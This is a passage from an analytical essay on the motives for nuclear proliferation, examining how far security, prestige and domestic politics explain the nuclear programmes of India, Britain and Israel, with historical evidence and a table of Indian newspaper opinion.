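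The political scientist Andrew Kennedy offers another defense of the security model. In *India's Nuclear Odyssey* (2011), he argues that India could wait because both superpowers implicitly backed it against China, and that it built weapons after this support faded and its disarmament diplomacy failed. This explains the delay without appealing to prestige. But it is hard to prove that an implicit guarantee existed, and India exploded its first device less than three years after signing a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, when Soviet support was strong.

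### The grievance against the treaty

Indian newspapers published few opinion pieces on nuclear weapons even after the Chinese test. Frey finds that the debate picked up only in the late 1960s, over the negotiation of the NPT. In 1965 India and other non-aligned countries had proposed a treaty under which the nuclear states would give up their weapons if everyone else agreed not to acquire any. The NPT instead let the five nuclear states keep their weapons and promise only to negotiate disarmament.

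Frey attributes the anger that followed to a norm of equality between states, rooted in the struggle against British rule. Many international arrangements favour strong countries, but the NPT puts its two classes of state in writing, so everyone could see the ranking and knew that others saw it too. The phrase "nuclear club" added to the anger, because British clubs in colonial India had admitted only white people.

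Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Vajpayee who became foreign minister in December 1998, gave the grievance its best-known name in his Foreign Affairs article *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. The title compares the treaty to South Africa's racial laws. Singh argued that if nuclear deterrence works for Western countries, there is no reason it should not work for India, and that the security of a few states cannot depend on having nuclear weapons while that of the rest depends on not having them.

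Singh's argument is about safety as much as dignity. A treaty that let China keep its bomb and denied India one was unequal and arguably also dangerous for India. Frey thinks India would have signed the treaty if it had assessed its security soberly. Whether this is right depends on how far India could trust China's promise not to threaten states without nuclear weapons.

### The explosion of 1974

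After Sarabhai died in 1971, scientists who favoured a bomb allied with the defence laboratories and lobbied Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. Sagan admits there is no firm evidence of why Gandhi approved it, because she asked no questions at the crucial secret meetings and did not explain her decision.

He infers a domestic motive from how Gandhi made the decision. She left out the armed forces and consulted only a few advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister heard about the final decision ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister two days before. India had no programme of further tests ready and was unprepared when Canada immediately withdrew its nuclear assistance.

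Gandhi's government badly needed a success after a long recession and large riots, and it was breaking a railway strike when the test took place. In a poll that June, 91 per cent of literate adults knew about the explosion, and 90 per cent of those who knew were personally proud of it. Support for Gandhi rose by a third in a month. The polling institute attributed part of the rise to her handling of the strike, though Sagan thinks the test mattered more. Gandhi later denied that domestic concerns had influenced her, but acknowledged that the test would have been useful in an election.

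The polls show what the test achieved, which may not be why Gandhi approved it. They also do not separate popularity from prestige, since people's pride may have come from thinking foreigners were impressed.

Frey connects the test with the war of 1971, in which India defeated Pakistan and East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh. According to deterrence theory, the victory should have reduced India's need for a bomb, but Indian strategists now saw their country as the region's leading power and wanted the rest of the world to acknowledge it. Four days after the test, The Hindu called the NPT one of the most unequal treaties ever signed and declared that India had ended the nuclear club's exclusiveness.

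India got little of the recognition it hoped for from foreign governments. One Indian commentator complained that Yugoslavia was the only friend to support it openly. China reacted mildly and accepted the claim that the explosion was peaceful, which Indian strategists took as arrogance. People who mainly wanted to be safe from China might have welcomed a calm response, although a deterrent is of little use if the country it is meant to deter doesn't take it seriously.

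### The secret arsenal

India did not test again for 24 years, and described its policy as keeping the nuclear option open. *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence* (Kampani, 1998), which relies largely on information released after the 1998 tests, reports that India in fact had a secret arsenal by 1990. The 1974 device had taken about two years to assemble and was so big that only a transport aircraft could have carried it. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi authorised scientists to develop usable weapons. They made the devices smaller and sturdier and added systems to prevent accidental explosions, while the air force adapted combat aircraft to drop them.

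Kampani acknowledges that the government may have released some of these details to make its own policy look like a continuation of earlier ones. But other sources, including leaks from intelligence agencies, tend to support the details.

Security explains this step better than prestige does, because India kept the arsenal secret. Pakistan was close to having its own bomb, and Brasstacks, a large Indian military exercise in 1986–87, had caused a crisis between the two countries. Frey finds that the crisis also shifted the newspaper debate, which had been mostly about morality, to warfare and strategy.

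### Why test openly in 1998?

On 11 and 13 May 1998 India tested five devices and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party, the BJP, had been in office for less than two months.

Kampani argues that the 1998 tests did not create a deterrent, since India already had one, and that no new threat explains them. India and China had signed agreements in 1993 and 1996 to keep their disputed border calm, and India had moved some of its mountain troops elsewhere. Vajpayee's two immediate predecessors both said the country had faced no threat when they left office. The BJP had already decided on tests in 1996, before Pakistan test-fired a new missile in April 1998, but its government lasted 13 days and the preparations needed 30. After the 1998 tests, Indian diplomats put more effort into gaining recognition for India as a nuclear power than into arms control talks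 with China or Pakistan.

On this account, the tests were a bid for open membership of the nuclear club. Kampani does not think that prestige was the only motive, though, and he names four domestic causes:

- The BJP wanted a strong state that would make up for what it saw as India's humiliation under colonial rule.
- It led a fragile coalition of 13 parties and hoped that national pride would win it a majority at an early election.
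- Many Indian strategists already believed that great powers need nuclear weapons.
- The nuclear and defence laboratories, whose reactors and weapons projects were years behind schedule, wanted money and political support.

India also had practical reasons to test soon. Many strategists feared that it would lose the chance, because the NPT had become permanent in 1995 and governments had agreed on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996. Some wanted recognition for economic as well as symbolic reasons. They hoped to use the tests to bargain with the United States, offering limits on India's arsenal if Washington lifted its restrictions on selling technology to India and tacitly accepted India's nuclear status.

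The government's own explanation was security. On 11 May Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton that India bordered an openly nuclear state that had attacked it in 1962. He meant China, which he also accused of helping Pakistan become a covert nuclear power, in a passage that The Quint reprints. According to Frontline, Indian officials had until then avoided naming the source of the threat. The letter became public only because someone leaked it to the New York Times, and Outlook India's *Rogue Letter* describes the Indian government's anger with Washington about the leak.

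The letter was private, but it went to a government likely to punish India, and fear of China was the excuse that government was most likely to accept. Vajpayee also changed his explanation to suit his audience. *Daily News* (1998) reported that four days later he told party workers the tests were not directed against any country. On 27 May he told parliament that national security had guided the decision, but he also called nuclear status "India's due, the right of one-sixth of human-kind".

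Frey adds that most Indian commentators were pleased when China reacted angrily to being named as the reason for the tests, because China was at last taking India seriously. Their pleasure fits a wish for recognition much better than a wish for safety.

The tests did have some military value. In a joint statement, the two agencies that built the devices listed a fission bomb of about 12 kilotons, a thermonuclear device of about 43 kilotons and three much smaller devices. They said the results would help them design weapons for different delivery systems. India may also have had less of a deterrent in 1998 than Kampani thought at the time. In a 2014 article, *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey*, he argued that secrecy had greatly delayed India's efforts to turn its devices into usable weapons.

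If India's deterrent was weak, the government still declared the country a nuclear power before fixing the parts that would matter most in a war. Frey points out that India could not hit China's main centres when it made the declaration, and it did not set up a formal nuclear command until January 2003. A government that wanted to be seen to have the bomb would act in that order, but so might one that feared losing the chance to test, since a test ban would not have stopped it from building missiles later.

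### What Indian newspapers argued about

Frey tried to measure how much status mattered by studying the opinion pages of five English-language newspapers: The Times of India, The Hindustan Times, The Hindu, The Indian Express and The Statesman. He chose them because they published the strategists who advised governments and shaped educated opinion. The sample contains 705 editorials and opinion articles, mainly from mid-1986 to mid-2003. Frey gave each article one main topic and scored it +1 if it clearly favoured the bomb, −1 if it clearly opposed the bomb and 0 otherwise.

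| Main topic | Articles | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic politics | 138 | 0.22 |
| Threat from Pakistan | 88 | 0.25 |
| American non-proliferation policy | 76 | 0.64 |
| The NPT | 74 | 0.62 |
| General and regional threats | 69 | 0.42 |
| The CTBT | 66 | 0.59 |
| India's status | 59 | 0.69 |
| Decision-making institutions | 41 | 0.32 |
| Science and self-reliance | 39 | 0.36 |
| Nuclear doctrine | 39 | 0.69 |
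| Threat from China | 16 | 0.81 |

The average was 0.45 across the whole sample and 0.71 in the two years before the 1998 tests. Frey classes the articles on India's status, American policy and the two treaties as being about the international nuclear order. They made up 39 per cent of the whole sample, but about 70 per cent of the articles between 1991 and 1996 and 73 per cent between 1996 and the tests. Their share then fell to 35 per cent. Only 16 articles were mainly about China, which most strategic analysts consider the reason for India's bomb. Frey concludes that status did more than security to bring about the tests.

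The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Only 59 of the 705 articles were directly about status. An article about the CTBT could be about discrimination, but it could also be about whether India would need more tests to defend itself. The 73 per cent comes from a period with 34 articles, of which 22 were about the CTBT. Frey's counts for the four periods also add up to 517 rather than 705. Newspapers follow events, and treaty negotiations were under way in 1995 and 1996.

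The small number of articles on China is also ambiguous. Those 16 articles favoured the bomb more strongly than any other group, and their views varied least. Commentators tend to write about what people dispute, so they may have written little about China because everyone already agreed about it.

Frey relies more on a close reading of the articles than on the counts. In an early trial, a computer search found that the words "China" and "threat" appeared together more often around the 1998 tests, which seemed to support the security model. When Frey read the articles, he found that many writers were celebrating China's discomfort. This is a good reason not to trust word counts, but close reading makes the result depend on one reader's judgement, as he acknowledges.

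Even if he read the articles correctly, they show what strategists thought and not why prime ministers acted. The general public was hardly involved. In a survey the year after the tests, 53.5 per cent of Indian voters had never heard of them.

### Equality or rank?

The articles written after the tests are the most revealing, because by then India had what it wanted and the writers could say what should happen next. C. Raja Mohan, one of India's leading strategic commentators, had for years attacked the NPT as discriminatory. Two months after the tests, he urged the United States to make room for India and suggested that India acknowledge the American interest in stopping further proliferation. By 2000 he was telling Indians to stop calling the NPT unfair. Muchkund Dubey, a former head of the foreign service, had called the CTBT discriminatory in 1996, but in July 1998 he wrote that it was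 "no longer discriminatory against us", since India had now shown that it had the necessary technology.

Frey calls this joining the club and closing the door. It suggests that these writers had wanted India to rank with the five recognized nuclear powers more than they had wanted all states to be equal. Many of them also thought Pakistan's bomb didn't deserve the same status as India's because it relied on foreign technology.

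The earlier grievance could still have been sincere, since people can honestly resent a rule that excludes them and lose interest in it once it no longer does. Not everyone changed sides, either. In the parliamentary debate that May, Pramothes Mukherjee objected that joining the nuclear club added nothing to the glory of India's traditions and abandoned the country's commitment to disarmament (Parliament of India, 1998).

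In 1985 Pakistan proposed at the United Nations that South Asia become a zone free of nuclear weapons, and only India and Bhutan voted against. The proposal would have treated India and Pakistan equally and preserved India's advantage in conventional forces. But China would have kept its bomb, so both concern about security and a wish for equality with the great powers can explain India's refusal.

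### Did the bomb bring recognition?

India's 1998 tests at first brought sanctions from the United States, Japan and others. That June, the UN Security Council condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests and recalled that neither country could be a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Vajpayee had told parliament that nuclear status was not for others to grant, but recognition under the treaty did depend on other states.

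American policy later changed. *India*, an article in *Open* magazine marking 25 years since the tests, dates the change in Washington's attitude to 1998 and contrasts American press coverage of visits by two Indian prime ministers, in 1994 and 2000. In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a civil nuclear agreement. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to international inspectors and continue to refrain from testing. The United States would change its law so that American companies could sell India nuclear fuel and technology.

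The agreement also needed the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries formed in response to India's 1974 explosion. Its rules barred nuclear sales to most countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear plants. The group exempted India in September 2008 under heavy American pressure, and the US Congress approved the agreement within weeks. India had secured something close to the bargain its strategists had hoped for in the 1990s.

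India gained much of the treatment given to nuclear-weapon states without being formally recognized as one. In the 2005 announcement, Bush called it "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", avoiding the NPT's term "nuclear-weapon state". The treaty did not change, and India remains outside it.

India may not have owed much of this to the bomb. Pakistan tested in the same month and has received no such exemption, so having nuclear weapons was not enough. By 2005 India also had a fast-growing economy, a good record of not exporting nuclear technology and a place in American plans for balancing China. India could have had the main practical benefit, access to foreign reactors and fuel, all along if it had joined the NPT without weapons, so in that respect the agreement removed a penalty that the bomb had brought.

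If India had not had the bomb, however, Washington would have had no reason to negotiate an exception, and many Indians saw the exception itself as the recognition they had sought. That recognition has not extended to a permanent seat on the Security Council. The other leading candidates, Japan, Germany and Brazil, also lack one, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

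## Britain: the bomb as a seat at the table

British politicians have more often treated standing as a means to influence, whereas de Gaulle wanted grandeur for France and many Indian strategists wanted recognition. The British argument is that other governments consult a nuclear power about matters they would otherwise settle without it. In his *Introduction* to a collection of British cabinet papers on the bomb, Michael Quinlan, the top official at the Ministry of Defence from 1988 to 1992, finds this argument alongside prestige and deterrence. He thinks ministers wanted prestige mainly so that other countries would take Britain seriously as it carried out its responsibilities around the world.

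The argument has three premises:

1. The bomb gets Britain into discussions it would otherwise miss.
2. Taking part in those discussions lets Britain change what other governments do.
3. The changes are worth what the bomb costs.

A government could believe all three claims without caring about rank for its own sake. If any of them is false, the argument fails, although Britain might still have other reasons to keep the bomb.

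### What Bevin, Bevan and Blair said

On 25 October 1946 a cabinet committee called GEN 75 discussed whether to build a plant for enriching uranium. The two economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, thought Britain could not afford it. According to *Cabinets and the Bomb* (Hennessy, 2011), the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived late after a good lunch and won the committee over. Bevin said he did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked at by an American secretary of state, as James Byrnes had just talked at him. He said Britain had to have the bomb whatever it cost, with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

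These words come from Michael Perrin, an official who attended the meeting and recalled them on BBC television in 1982. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* notes that they do not appear in the committee's records. But the minutes do record an argument that holding back would hurt both Britain's prestige and its chances of American cooperation.

In 1954 Winston Churchill's cabinet decided to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Edwin Plowden, who ran the atomic energy programme, remembered Churchill saying, "It's the price we pay to sit at the top table". This too is a recollection from more than thirty years later, but the military chiefs told ministers in writing at the time that the weapon would strengthen Britain's influence as a world power and put it "on terms" with the United States and Russia.

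Aneurin Bevan, a leader of the Labour left, had long opposed the bomb. In October 1957 he surprised his supporters by telling the party conference that a motion to renounce it would "send the British Foreign Secretary naked into the conference chamber". He may have been thinking of Britain's alliances and agreements more than of the weapon itself, although the line sounds like a claim that diplomats need a bomb to be heard. Time's *Ready for Power* quotes him warning just beforehand against demolishing "the whole fabric of British international relations" with nothing to replace it. He also had a personal reason to sound responsible, since he was then Labour's shadow foreign secretary, and the London Review of Books notes that people usually explain his change of position that way.

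Tony Blair's government decided in December 2006 to replace the submarines that carry Trident, Britain's American-made nuclear missile. In public, Blair stressed security, writing in the foreword to the policy paper that future prime ministers needed to know that no aggressor could escalate a crisis beyond Britain's control. In his 2010 memoir, which Hennessy quotes, Blair admitted that he had hesitated. He wrote that the case against Trident was reasonable, but that giving it up would be "too big a downgrading of our status as a nation" and too big a risk in an uncertain world. He mentioned status first, but the order doesn't show which reason mattered more to him.

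### The case for deterrence

When ministers formally approved the bomb on 8 January 1947, NATO was more than two years away and no treaty bound the United States to defend Britain. History of Government's *What’s the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, says the decision was "not just a question of prestige". It cites the official historian Margaret Gowing, who concluded that Britain could be sure of having a nuclear deterrent only if it made one.

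NATO weakened this argument, and by the 1960s officials were also using another, known as the second centre of decision. Even if a Soviet leader doubted the American guarantee, he would also have to bet that the British prime minister would not retaliate, which made an attack more dangerous. Ritchie (2014), in *Response to the Trident Commission Report*, objects that Japan, South Korea, Germany or Turkey could make the same argument. The objection is a good reason for a British government to be careful about using the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

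In private, ministers also talked about security. In November 1964 Harold Wilson and two colleagues agreed that three missile submarines were the minimum Britain would need if NATO broke up. George Brown, another minister, then argued for three for the opposite reason, that with only three Britain could not be sure of always having one at sea, so nobody could regard the force as independent.

Britain's spending is better evidence of why it wanted the bomb than its ministers' statements. It has kept a missile submarine hidden at sea at all times since 1969, which is expensive and not visible to other countries. In the 1970s it also paid for Chevaline, a project to help its warheads get past the missile defences around Moscow, and governments of both parties concealed this from Parliament until 1980. France's bombers in the 1960s, by contrast, could not reach Moscow and fly home. Britain's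 choices look much more like those of a government that wanted its weapons to work. But they don't rule out a wish for influence in Washington, because American officials knew about Chevaline and could judge its quality.

### Does the bomb bring access?

Britain's permanent seat on the UN Security Council is the most common example of access attributed to the bomb, and the weakest. The UN Charter named the five permanent members in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test. Britain held its seat for seven years without a bomb, and France for nearly fifteen. Removing either would require an amendment to the Charter, which any permanent member can block. In July 2014 the defence secretary, Philip Hammond, nonetheless agreed with another MP that surrendering the deterrent would weaken Britain's position as a permanent member. He may have meant that Britain would find it harder to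 justify its seat without the bomb, which is possible but hard to test.

American nuclear cooperation is a better example. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project, and under a 1943 agreement the United States needed Britain's consent to use the weapon. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information even with close allies. Records published by the US Department of State show that in 1947 an American official thought the law ruled out a fuller exchange, and suggested that the British list twelve or fourteen specific obstacles they wanted help with. In a parliamentary debate, an MP complained that no British observer had attended an American nuclear explosion since 1947 (Hansard, 1951).

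Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and hydrogen bombs in the Pacific from 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, and only Britain qualified. The two governments signed an agreement that is still in force, and the United States later sold Britain missiles for its submarines. Quinlan thinks the Pacific tests changed American minds by proving British competence. Sputnik probably helped too, because it made Washington more eager to pool its allies' scientific work.

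The bomb clearly brought Britain access in this case, but mainly access to help with building bombs. That help was worth a lot of money to a country that wanted nuclear weapons. Quinlan estimates that France, which had much less help, almost always bore a burden several times as heavy as Britain's. A country without a nuclear programme would have had no use for most of the help Britain received.

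The test ban talks of 1963 are evidence that the bomb gave Britain wider diplomatic access. A committee of eighteen countries, including eight that belonged to neither Cold War bloc, had been discussing a ban in Geneva since 1962. But only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took part in the final negotiations in Moscow in July 1963. France had the bomb and stayed out by choice. Other close American allies, such as Canada and West Germany, did not attend, so friendship with Washington does not explain Britain's place.

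### Does access bring influence?

The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had pressed President Kennedy to keep trying for a test ban, and in the spring of 1963 they wrote jointly to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to propose the talks. Macmillan therefore had some influence on whether the negotiations took place, but less on how they ended. The American and Soviet negotiators did most of the bargaining. Macmillan wanted a ban on all tests, but the Americans and Soviets could not agree on how many inspections were necessary to detect underground explosions, and the treaty did not cover underground tests.

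The Suez crisis of 1956 counts against the argument, because Britain already had the bomb and still had to withdraw. Investors sold the pound, and the United States refused to support an international loan until Britain agreed to leave Egypt. But Suez is not a very fair test, because British bombers were only just starting to carry nuclear weapons that year, and ministers had kept their invasion plan secret from Washington, so they were not using whatever access they had. The crisis does show that a nuclear state can still be financially vulnerable.

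Quinlan observes that the cabinet papers rarely explain how the bomb was supposed to give Britain influence over the United States. American officials seem to have valued Britain's bomb only moderately. Quinlan recalls a 1979 conversation in which Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, called it "modestly advantageous" that Britain should remain a nuclear power, stressing "modestly".

Britain's dependence on American help could also give Washington influence over London. Hermann Bondi, chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence in the early 1970s, thought that if the Americans stopped all their help at once, Britain would be without a weapon within months. Yet Quinlan found no sign that they had ever threatened to do this to get their way on other issues, even when they wanted British troops in Vietnam and Wilson would not send them. In its 2006 policy paper, quoted in Arms Control Wonk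 (2006), the British government likewise denied that the United States had ever used the relationship to influence British foreign policy. The absence of a threat from the papers is only moderately reassuring, because both sides might have understood one without writing it down.

### Is the influence worth the cost?

In June 2026 the government committed £64 billion over four years to nuclear work (UK government, *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*), a little over a fifth of its planned £298 billion defence spending for the period. The sum overstates the cost of the deterrent because it includes nuclear-powered submarines that will carry only conventional weapons. The four new missile submarines have a budget of £31 billion and a £10 billion contingency. A ministry official told MPs in 2026 that they were still within the budget and contingency, but that nuclear work as a whole was heading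 for 20 to 25 per cent of the defence budget (Salisbury CND's *Nukes 20-25% MoD Budget*, reposting the UK Defence Journal).

Nobody can put a monetary value on the influence the bomb brings Britain. If Britain needs the bomb for its safety, the government would pay for it anyway, and any influence comes at no extra cost. Otherwise, influence alone has to justify the full cost, and the evidence from 1956, 1958 and 1963 is too thin for that.

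The money spent on nuclear weapons could also buy influence in other ways. Blair acknowledged that helicopters and anti-terrorist equipment would be more useful in the wars Britain was likely to fight. Prospect's *Nuclear demonstration* argues that Britain's political status would rise if it gave up the bomb, because it would no longer look like America's puppet. *Evidence submitted to the Trident Commission by General Sir Hugh Beach* (2011) points out that nearly every other state has permanently renounced nuclear weapons and seems to manage without them.

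### Why giving up the bomb looks worse than never having had it

Canada also took part in the wartime bomb project but never built a weapon, and hardly anyone thinks of this as a national decline. If Britain disarmed, it would be in much the same position as Canada, yet Blair expected disarmament to be a "downgrading".

Part of the reason may be loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. People judge their position against what they already have, and Britain has had the bomb for over seventy years.

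O'Neill's account of prestige suggests another reason. Unlike a country that has never had the bomb, Britain would be giving up its nuclear status publicly, the reverse of a first test. Some foreign governments might privately admire the decision but expect others to see it as a sign of decline. Britain would then lose prestige even if no government actually thought less of it.

Quinlan finds in the cabinet papers a "gut reluctance" to let France be the only nuclear power in Western Europe. Since France is an ally, this suggests that ministers cared about Britain's rank relative to France, not only about deterring Moscow.

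However, Britain also has reasons for caution about disarming that have nothing to do with status. Rebuilding a nuclear force would be very slow and expensive, so a mistake would be hard to correct. Hennessy thinks prime ministers also fear being blamed if a threat appeared after they had given up the bomb. Blair recalled asking Gordon Brown, who succeeded him, to imagine announcing in the House of Commons that they had decided to scrap it. They agreed that they were not going to do that. They may have been concerned about the country's rank, or about their own careers.

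If states mind losing a status symbol more than lacking one, status better explains why they keep nuclear weapons than why they build them. It would also be easier to persuade a government not to start a weapons programme than to end one.

### Britain's programme in 2026

Four Dreadnought submarines will replace the Vanguard class from the early 2030s, and Britain is designing a new warhead for their Trident missiles. In June 2025 the government decided to buy at least 12 F-35A aircraft, which will give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998.

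The official case for Britain's nuclear weapons barely mentions status. *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a government guide published in August 2026, says their purpose is to preserve peace, prevent coercion and deter aggression. It cites Russia's behaviour and China's growing arsenal. It also claims strong public support but gives no polling figures, and a poll showing support would not establish whether people wanted the weapons for safety or for status.

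Recent government documents on the deterrent give jobs much more prominence than international standing. The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) puts the deterrent under the heading "Backing British", with shipbuilding and skills, rather than under "Stepping Up UK Leadership". A month later, the Prime Minister's Office's *Burnham drives defence to deliver security and growth in every postcode* (2026) presented another £8.4 billion for nuclear submarines as a source of apprenticeships. This fits the domestic politics model, although a government would probably advertise the jobs whatever its reason for wanting the submarines.

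The government's silence about status is weak evidence that status no longer matters. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent inquiry, concluded that status was not a compelling reason to keep the bomb. According to Naval Technology, it also advised British representatives to "downplay any linkage" between status and nuclear weapons, because talk of status would weaken support for disarmament elsewhere. Ritchie replied that a connection can be real even if it is politically unwise to mention it. Blair's memoir shows that a prime minister can stress security in public while also thinking about status.

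The F-35A purchase fits the seat-at-the-table argument better than the submarines do. The bombs would stay under American control, so the aircraft do not add to Britain's independent deterrent or strengthen the second centre of decision, but they give Britain a direct part in a NATO mission it had previously supported only with conventional forces. *UK to expand nuclear deterrent with new fighter jets amid ‘rising risks’* (2025) reports that Downing Street called the purchase the "biggest strengthening" of Britain's nuclear posture in a generation. The purchase also has a straightforward security explanation, since Washington wants Europeans to do more for their own defence and more aircraft would make NATO's nuclear force harder for Russia to destroy.

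## Israel: a bomb that is not displayed

France, Britain and India announced their first nuclear tests, so each could have hoped to impress foreigners. Israel built its first nuclear devices in 1967 and has never announced a test or a weapon. That secrecy is hard to explain if states want the bomb for show.

Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear programme, and Benjamin Frankel described this practice in a 1990 article as opaque proliferation. Choi (2017), in *Opaque Nuclear Strategy*, lists the features they found in opaque nuclear states:

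- They do not test nuclear weapons.
- They deny having them.
- They make no direct nuclear threats.
- They have no military doctrine for nuclear weapons.
- They do not deploy them.
- They allow no open debate about nuclear policy.
- They keep the nuclear programme separate from other national policies.

Israel fits only part of the list. Experts believe it can deliver nuclear weapons by missile, aircraft and submarine, but it has not acknowledged a test, declared an arsenal or published a nuclear doctrine. Its officials neither confirm nor deny that it has the bomb, and military censors make Israeli journalists attribute any factual statement about the arsenal to "foreign sources".

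This secrecy makes the history uncertain. In *Israel*, a 2008 book chapter, Cohen warns that the core facts are incomplete and that some of his interpretation is speculative.

### Dimona and the American inspectors

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, started the programme in the mid-to-late 1950s. According to Cohen, he feared that the Arab states would not accept the outcome of the 1948 war and might one day attack together. Israel was small and had no formal ally, and the Holocaust had convinced him that it needed its own insurance against destruction. None of its enemies had nuclear weapons, and Sagan suggests that Israel may be one of the best examples of a state that built them to defend itself against conventional armies.

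In 1957 France secretly agreed to help build a nuclear complex at Dimona, in the Negev desert. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) calls the project a secret within a secret, because the complex included a six-storey underground plant for extracting weapons-grade plutonium from used reactor fuel. After the United States discovered Dimona in late 1960, Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament that it was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science.

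In 1963 President Kennedy warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if the US government could not get reliable information about the reactor, according to letters published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

American teams visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969, and its staff spent weeks before each visit disguising parts of the site. Israel finished an underground plant there by 1965 and was producing plutonium in it by 1966. In April 1967 the visiting team reported that Dimona had no such plant, either finished or under construction. A few weeks later, as war with its Arab neighbours approached, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices for the first time. It planned to explode one as a demonstration if the country's existence was in danger. Cohen and Burr report that no outsiders knew about this at the time,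 and that it became public only in 2017.

Two earlier decisions are strong evidence against a prestige motive. Ben-Gurion rejected a proposal by Shimon Peres, who managed the project, that Israel take concrete steps to join the nuclear club. His successor, Levi Eshkol, prohibited a full-scale test, although he gave the project's leaders little other political guidance. Both prime ministers continued to fund the weapon but refused steps that would have brought recognition.

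Israeli strategists, unlike their French counterparts, worked out early what the bomb was for. In the mid-to-late 1960s they identified four situations that might justify using it: an Arab army breaking through into populated areas, the destruction of Israel's air force, devastating air attacks or chemical or biological attacks on its cities, and a nuclear attack. Israel later bought German submarines, which experts presume can carry nuclear weapons and would survive a surprise attack. A government that mainly wanted to impress foreigners would have had little reason to spend money on a capability it would not admit to having.

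### The 1969 understanding

From the mid-1960s Israel promised that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In November 1968, while negotiating the sale of American Phantom jets, the Pentagon official Paul Warnke asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what "introduce" meant. Rabin personally thought that a state introduced nuclear weapons by testing or publicly acknowledging them, while Warnke thought that having all the parts of a weapon was enough (documents edited by Burr and Cohen, 2014). Each government kept its own interpretation.

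As Rabin interpreted Israel's promise, the country could build an entire arsenal but could not carry out the kind of public act that, in O'Neill's account, gives a bomb its prestige.

The following year, senior Pentagon officials wanted to use the jets to pressure Israel into stopping. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that doing nothing would involve the United States in "a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in a draft memorandum that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He suggested that Washington's real aim might be to keep Israel's weapons from becoming "an established international fact". Nixon decided not to use the jets as leverage.

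On 26 September 1969 Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone. No written record of their agreement has surfaced. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later documents that Meir promised not to test, declare or otherwise reveal the weapons. The White House then stopped pressing Israel and ended the visits to Dimona. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the NPT. As late as 1975 the State Department would not tell Congress it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced.

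### How the secret came out

The secret was out by 1970, when the New York Times reported that Israel had the bomb or the parts for one. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite detected a flash over the South Atlantic. In his 2019 evidence to the House of Lords, *Israel's Nuclear Opacity/Exemption*, Cohen writes that it was apparently a small Israeli test, but the US government said it could not confirm scientifically what had happened. Hymans listed it as a likely test in his 2006 book, but wrote in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* (2010) that Israel has apparently never tested. If the flash was an Israeli test, Israel held it over a remote ocean and never admitted to it, so it is not evidence that Israel wanted to display its bomb.

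In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, described the programme to the London Sunday Times. His account convinced most experts that Israel had an advanced arsenal. Foreign governments reacted mildly. Cohen finds that Norway, which had supplied heavy water for the reactor, was the only Western country whose government took up the matter, and it did so only because the opposition forced it to.

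Israel repeatedly said it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons. In *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*, Ramberg writes, "No one believes the refrain." In February 2025 Cohen and Burr reported that Israel still refused to confirm or deny its nuclear status, and that no American president had acknowledged the Israeli bomb since the 1969 deal.

### What the counterexample refutes

A single state that built the bomb without wanting prestige would refute the claim that prestige is necessary for proliferation. Israel appears to be such a state.

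Israel's case is consistent with the weaker claim that prestige moved some other states, because the evidence about de Gaulle or Indian strategists does not depend on what Israel's leaders wanted. It is also only weak evidence against the claim that a desire for prestige makes a state more likely to build the bomb, just as one lifelong smoker with healthy lungs is weak evidence that smoking is safe.

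Even the stronger claim, that prestige is always part of the motive, is refuted only if Israel's leaders didn't want prestige, and secrecy alone doesn't prove they didn't. A defender of the claim could reply that Israel's open secret brings it respect anyway, that its leaders wanted the bomb out of private pride, or that they would have displayed it if the United States had let them.

### Can an open secret earn respect?

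Prestige in O'Neill's sense doesn't require an official announcement. Since at least 1986, nearly every government has thought that Israel has the bomb and that other governments think so too. In his evidence to the House of Lords, Cohen describes an Israeli view that opacity gives the country both deterrence and "the political prestige associated with nuclear weapons" with almost no drawbacks.

But Hymans gives no example of another government deferring to Israel out of respect for its bomb. Opacity also makes such deference harder, since friendly governments pretend not to know about the weapons. He adds that the policy regularly embarrasses Israel at diplomatic meetings. He thinks the many supposed slips of the tongue by Israeli leaders show that, at some level, they would like to end the ambiguity. If he is right, they may feel they are missing some recognition, or they may want to make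 their deterrent clearer.

The timing is a bigger problem for this reply. Any respect Israel gained after the secret came out can explain why Ben-Gurion started the programme in the 1950s only if he expected the secret to come out. What is known of his decisions suggests he hoped the programme would stay secret.

### Pride without an audience

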